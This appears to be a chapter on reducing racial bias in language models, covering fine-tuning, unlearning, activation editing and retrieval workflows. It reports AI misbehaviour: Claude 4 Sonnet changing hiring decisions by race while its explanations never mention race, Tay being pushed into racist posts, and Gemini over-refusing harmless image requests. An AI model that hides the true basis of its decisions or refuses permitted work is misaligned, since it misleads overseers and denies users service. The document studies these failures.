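Once an audit has found a racial gap, a developer can try to close it by changing the training data, the model's training, its internal activity or the software around it. The training data is the earliest place to intervene. Raters called fewer African American English (AAE) tweets offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was in, and simulated players relied less on colour when they trained in less biased communities or met the same partners more often. But a company that starts from someone else's finished model can't change that model's training data, so it has to deal with the associations the model already has.

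### Training on matched pairs

Matched-pair fine-tuning trains a model to give the same answer to two texts that differ only in race or a proxy for it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) measured how dialect bias changes when a model compares two people directly, then tried this fine-tuning for African American English.

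Three models scored each tweet in the 2,019 pairs from Hofmann and colleagues' study on 12 traits, using a scale of 1 to 5. The traits came in opposites, such as intelligence and stupidity. In one condition the model received a single tweet, and in the other it received the African American English and standard English versions together and scored both. The effect size was the average score difference within pairs, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

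When the models scored tweets one at a time, all three rated standard English higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, mostly by small to moderate amounts. Seeing both versions together widened most of the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average. These are some of the average scores from the side-by-side condition, with standard English first and AAE second:

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
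|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84, 3.03 | 3.51, 2.87 | 3.31, 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01, 2.61 | 3.13, 2.82 | 2.89, 2.30 |
| Stupidity | 1.17, 1.86 | 1.69, 2.08 | 1.96, 2.81 |
| Laziness | 1.43, 1.72 | 1.76, 2.14 | 2.12, 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01, 2.79 | 3.48, 3.20 | 3.03, 3.00 |

The convention that AAE is informal might explain the gap in articulation, but not the one in laziness.

Comparison probably widens the gaps because the two tweets say the same thing, so the model has little except dialect to tell them apart. Real applicants would also differ in what they say, so comparing them could have a smaller effect. The effect also varied between models, and other versions of Llama had smaller side-by-side gaps than Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B's results are hard to compare across conditions because it refused to score about 40% of the single tweets but only 11% of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3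 almost never refused, so its results are the clearest evidence.

Telling DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini which tweet was in AAE further widened the gaps in the side-by-side comparisons. This is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that human feedback had reduced overt bias, although Kondapally and colleagues think it contradicts it. Hofmann's overt prompts named Black people, while these prompts named a dialect. A model may have learned not to insult a racial group without learning to treat that group's dialect fairly.

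#### What the training changed

To reduce the bias, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of each tweet the score it had originally given the standard-English version. If the model had given "I am so happy" a 4 for intelligence and "I be so happy" a 3, they trained it to give both a 4. They used 1,376 pairs, and the training took about an hour.

When the model scored tweets one at a time, the gap narrowed for several negative traits, including laziness and incoherence, but widened for others, including intelligence, articulation and aggression. When it scored them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The paper's introduction gives a different list of improved traits, so the results for any one trait are uncertain. Instructing the model not to let dialect influence its scores sometimes worked better, though the effect varied more from run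 to run.

The side-by-side results were probably poor partly because the training examples contained only single tweets. Training on both formats would test this. The targets were also unreliable, because Llama's scores for the same tweet often changed when the researchers repeated the question.

After training, the model refused only about 5% of AAE tweets and 3% of standard ones. This is arguably a drawback, since refusing to judge how lazy someone is from a tweet is sensible. A safer first step for the delivery company would be to have its agent score each application separately, which avoids the amplification without training. Neither training nor separate scoring would remove a bias triggered by names or postcodes.

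### Unlearning stereotypes

Another kind of training makes stereotyped sentences less probable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, combine three aims in one quantity that training minimises:

loss = α₁ × (forgetting loss) + α₂ × (retention loss) + α₃ × (distance from the original model)

The forgetting loss falls as stereotyped sentences become less probable, and the retention loss falls as their opposites become more probable. The last term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to what they were. The three α values weight the three terms.

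An older approach maximised the model's error on unwanted text, which can ruin the model because the pressure never stops. The newer forgetting loss pushes less as the unwanted text becomes less probable. With its one adjustable setting at 1, the loss equals 2 ln(1 + *r*), where *r* is a sentence's current probability divided by its original probability. The downward push on the sentence's log probability is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the sentence is a tenth as probable as it was originally.

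Training can also go too far and leave a model that favours the opposite stereotype. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues put a few counter-stereotyped sentences among those to be forgotten. They also swap the two sets for any type of bias whose score falls below 50%. The score is the share of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable than its opposite, so 50% is the target. These are the scores for race on two benchmarks:

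| Model | StereoSet, before | StereoSet, after | CrowS-Pairs, before | CrowS-Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 61.4 | 50.4 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.0 | 48.2 | 62.2 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.2 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 50.3 |

The method lowered scores by at most 1.4 points on a test of whether models prefer meaningful sentences to irrelevant ones, whereas a rival method lowered Llama's score by 26 points. The retention loss did much to keep scores high. Without it, GPT-2 Large scored 58 after 1,000 training steps, compared with 93 for the full method.

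The CrowS-Pairs results are more convincing than the StereoSet results, because the training examples came from StereoSet. They are also more relevant to race, since StereoSet's "race" category divides people by nationality. But a score of 50% is only an average, so a model could get it by strongly endorsing half of the stereotypes and strongly rejecting the other half. The benchmarks also mostly name the group, so they don't show whether unlearning helps people whose dialect signals their race.

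Liu and colleagues then took the adjustments they had learned for the original Mistral and Llama models and added them to versions that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Llama's StereoSet score for race fell from 65.4 to 53.5 and Mistral's from 65.5 to 54.1, with little effect on other tasks. The researchers conclude that the bias forms in pretraining and survives fine-tuning, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. They also predict that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased, but this doesn't follow from their results because they never fine-tuned a model after debiasing it. Fine-tuning could reintroduce the bias if raters mark AAE down.

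### Editing the model's internal activity

A developer can also change the numbers a model computes as it reads, without changing its parameters. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in those numbers. Developers can estimate that direction by averaging the numbers over each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other.

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers. Applications with white names average (6, 8) and applications with Black names average (3, 4). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8). An application's position along that direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The white average is at 10 and the Black average at 5, so the midpoint is 7.5. The edit moves every application to the midpoint:

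new activity = old activity − (position − 7.5) × *u*

| Application | Before | Position | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | (7, 6) | 9 | (6.1, 4.8) |
| Jamal | (4, 2) | 4 | (6.1, 4.8) |

The two applications differed only along the race direction, so they are now identical. Any difference at right angles to that direction, such as one in experience, would remain. Moving both to position 0 would also make them identical, at (1.6, −1.2), but 0 is far from the usual range of 5 to 10, and the model might not work properly with numbers it doesn't normally produce.

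#### Hiring with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this midpoint method after finding that instructions alone were unreliable. They gave models real résumés, with names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. The warnings kept bias close to zero when the prompt contained little other context.

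The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when these models answered only "yes" or "no". Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Averaged over the four warnings, the largest difference in interview rates was about 12 points, and it reached 15 with some individual warnings. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

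Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. On 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, it never mentioned either in its explanation.

The direction of the bias suggests that training against prejudice had overcorrected, which would also fit Gao and colleagues' finding that many newer models favoured Black names. Karvonen and Marks tested a narrower explanation, that phrases praising diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the bias. When they deleted those phrases from the prompt, the bias remained about as large.

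Internal editing brought the gaps in four open-weight models below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The researchers had found the race and gender directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on text quite unlike those scenarios. It also reduced a bias towards applicants in alumni groups of historically Black colleges, although the race direction came from names. This matters because a company can delete a name from a résumé more easily than it can delete every proxy for race.

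The method lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Moving positions to zero had broken the Gemma-3 models altogether. As with probes, the delivery company couldn't use the method on a model it rents over the internet. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates, and a direction that separates those groups may not reduce bias against an applicant with a Moroccan name.

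#### Steering towards AAE

A developer may want a model to respond to dialect rather than ignore it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from the complaint that models change people's writing. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than with "Imma stay in my room".

The remedy adds a dialect direction to the model's activity. The researchers computed it from 7,000 pairs of tweets, subtracting the average activity for standard English from the average for AAE. To choose where to add it, they scrambled the AAE features in a sentence, restored the original activity in one layer at a time, and noted which layers did most to bring back a preference for AAE. They then applied the direction at the best four layers, giving more weight to those with the larger effects. The table shows how often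 each model continued AAE text in AAE:

| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning in every model, and better than prompting. When given standard English, the models still continued in standard English almost as often as before steering, although Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting it. Three native speakers, who did not know which text was which, judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the original a better match in 10%. These judges were members of the research team, so an independent panel would be more persuasive.

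The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. In a larger audit of the same corpus, Gemma-3 continued AAE tweets in AAE 63.4% of the time without steering, more than its steered result here. The two figures come from different samples of tweets, but the difference is still surprisingly large.

Steering also made the models label a tweet's sentiment more consistently across the two dialects. The study didn't test whether steering reduced stereotypes about the writer, and it could plausibly strengthen them, because adding the AAE direction makes the model's activity more like its activity when it reads AAE. Hofmann and colleagues found that models reading AAE associated the writer with words such as "lazy". A developer should therefore run matched-guise probing on a steered model before using it to judge people. A writing assistant could ask users which dialect they want,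 as Black users have requested in research that the paper cites.

### Instructions, retrieval and other agents

Companies that can't retrain or edit a model can still change its input and how they handle its answers. Instructing the model to avoid bias is the cheapest option, but Karvonen and Marks show that an instruction that works in a simple test may fail with a company's real prompt.

In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) had five models invent patients with each of ten diseases. They instructed the models to match the racial distribution of real American patients and avoid stereotypes. For every disease, the racial distribution of every model's invented patients differed significantly from the real one. A model that invents one patient at a time may be unable to keep to overall proportions, so software that picked each patient's race at random according to the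 real distribution would work better than an instruction.

Xing and Gouliev's second experiment tested retrieval. They gave the models ten real emergency cases, changing only whether the patient was Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and asked for a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses. They compared how highly each model ranked the three diagnoses that experts considered most important. DeepSeek V3 did best, so the researchers built it into a workflow of two agents. The first searched the web and drew up a list of diagnoses. The second revised the list using a library of real cases with experts' diagnoses. The researchers told it to give the library 90% of the weight and the web search 10%.

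Retrieval could reduce bias by giving the model the same evidence whatever the patient's race. Most of the measurements improved slightly:

| Measure | DeepSeek V3 alone | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in rank between racial groups | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Median *p*-value | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Share of comparisons with a significant difference | 0 | 0.0167 |

The 0.0167 in the last row is one comparison out of 60 (ten cases, each with six pairs of racial groups). Even an unbiased system could produce one by chance, so the result may not be a setback. The *p*-values are also a poor measure of improvement, because they show how surprising a difference would be if race had no effect, not how large the difference is.

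This is weak evidence that the workflow reduces bias. DeepSeek V3 had already shown no significant differences, so there was little to improve. The second agent could also have looked up the answer if the library contained the test cases or close matches. The researchers did not check whether the diagnoses were equally accurate for every racial group, and no doctor reviewed them. The workflow would also pass on any bias in its library. If experts had underestimated Black patients' pain, for example, the agent would retrieve that judgement along with the diagnosis.

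A second agent can be useful as a checker if it has a specific fault to look for. Having an auditor tag biased memories roughly halved the growth of bias when the auditor was a capable model, but made the bias worse in some cases when it was a small one. A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may share its stereotypes, as Nguyen and colleagues' conferring agents did. The delivery company could avoid this by using ordinary software to swap the name on each application, run the agent again, and send the case to a person if the recommendation changed. This doubles the computation for each decision and catches only the proxies that the software swaps.

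### Holding back what users teach

All of these repairs can be undone if the system keeps learning from users. Tay's makers had prepared safe answers on some racial topics, but users still got it to post racist messages within a day. Ordinary politeness can also do harm. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked assistants that had failed them, and the assistants learned from those failed conversations. The delivery company should therefore store what users might teach its agent without applying it immediately.

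It could gather a month of conversations, remove repeated messages that look like a coordinated campaign, and train a copy of the model on the rest. The copy should pass the same paired tests before it replaces the working model. A manager's thumbs-up can't replace those tests, because the manager sees only one applicant's figure.

A company should compare each new version of its system with the original as well as with the previous version. Suppose every update adds half a percentage point to a racial gap, and the test can reliably detect only increases of 2 points or more. Each update will probably pass when compared with the previous version, but after four updates the gap will have grown by 2 points, enough for a comparison with the original to detect.

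If the bias is in memory, the company can easily undo an update by deleting the notes responsible. A conversation used in training is harder to remove because its effects mix with those of thousands of others across the model's parameters. The practical solution is to keep every earlier version and go back to one that passed testing. A record of which conversations went into each version would then help the company find what caused the problem. The drawback is that useful corrections from users also have to wait for the next release.

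### When the aims conflict

Most of these remedies aim at equal treatment, so that the same application gets the same answer whatever the applicant's race. They don't guarantee equal outcomes. In the earlier example of 600 applicants, a program gave high ratings to 200 of the 300 white applicants and 100 of the 300 Black applicants. If the company hires everyone with a high rating, 240 of the 300 people it hires (80%) will do well.

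If the company instead hires 150 people from each group, it must turn away 50 white applicants with high ratings and hire 50 Black applicants with low ones, of whom only 20% are expected to do well. The total expected to do well falls to 210, and some people with the same rating now get different decisions because of race. If supervisors mark Black staff down, "does well" underestimates them, and the real loss could be smaller. Changing the model can't settle whether the company should make this trade. If the difference in ratings comes from who owns a car, a model could make no use of race and still produce the unequal result. Helping new dispatchers with transport might reduce the difference without requiring the company to treat equally rated applicants differently.

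#### Ignoring race or using it

Equal treatment is also sometimes the wrong goal. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a fair model must recognise when a difference between groups matters. For instance, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing ways of reducing bias could make models worse at this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses the value-based part of the same benchmark. It tests whether models can identify cases that call for different treatment, and whether they can distinguish those cases from ones that don't. The second test is needed because a model that always treated groups differently would pass the first.

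Xing and Gouliev's clinical study uses two conflicting standards and doesn't reconcile them. In the first experiment, they expect a model to use race, because some diseases are more common in some groups. In the second, they count any effect of race on the ranking of diagnoses as bias. A doctor might defend a small difference in ranking if the disease is more common in the patient's group. Another might object that race is a crude proxy for family history or living conditions, and that the model should ask about those directly.

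Sun, Mao and colleagues argue in *Aligned but Blind* (2025) that ignoring race can cause bias. They asked Llama 3 70B to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Before safety training and other fine-tuning, the model paired "black" with the negative, guilty or weapon-related word 64% of the time, and afterwards it did so 91% of the time. Yet the same training reduced how often the model agreed with such links when asked outright, from 50% to 8%. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers found that the trained version represented "black" mainly as a colour. They think this is why it failed to activate what it had learned about avoiding racism.

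To test this, they fine-tuned the smaller model on 431 examples. Each paired an input that used "black" and "white" ambiguously with an answer that treated them as racial terms. The model's biased pairings fell from 97% to 42%. Training only the early layers had about the same effect, and raised the share of replies without a clear answer from 0.7% to 3.7%, compared with 17% when they trained all the layers.

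These results are good evidence that making a model notice race can change its answers, but it is less clear that the original answers were racist. Revolvers are often black, so a model that reads "black" as a colour could match the two without racial bias. With names such as DeShawn and Jake in place of the colours, the larger model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, less than chance.

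Sun and colleagues' remedy strengthens a model's representation of race, while Karvonen and Marks's neutralises it. The two remedies suit different jobs. A moderator deciding whether a remark is racist needs to know that it refers to race, but a recruiter choosing between two identical résumés doesn't need to know the candidates' race. An agent that does both jobs would need a way to turn such edits on and off.

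#### Overcorrection

A remedy for bias can cause new errors when it is applied everywhere, as happened with Google's Gemini in February 2024. Image generators had often shown a narrow range of people. For example, most of Stable Diffusion's financial managers were white men. Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range, and it then produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) also reports that it apparently refused to show white people. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

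Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior executive blamed tuning that had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and a model that had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He said Google had not intended Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

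According to Raghavan, a request for football players should produce a range of people, a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, and a historical scene should be accurate. Gemini's Black Vikings would have scored well on a test that measured only the variety of the images. Google could have caught the fault by testing all three kinds of request and counting unnecessary variety and refusals as errors too.
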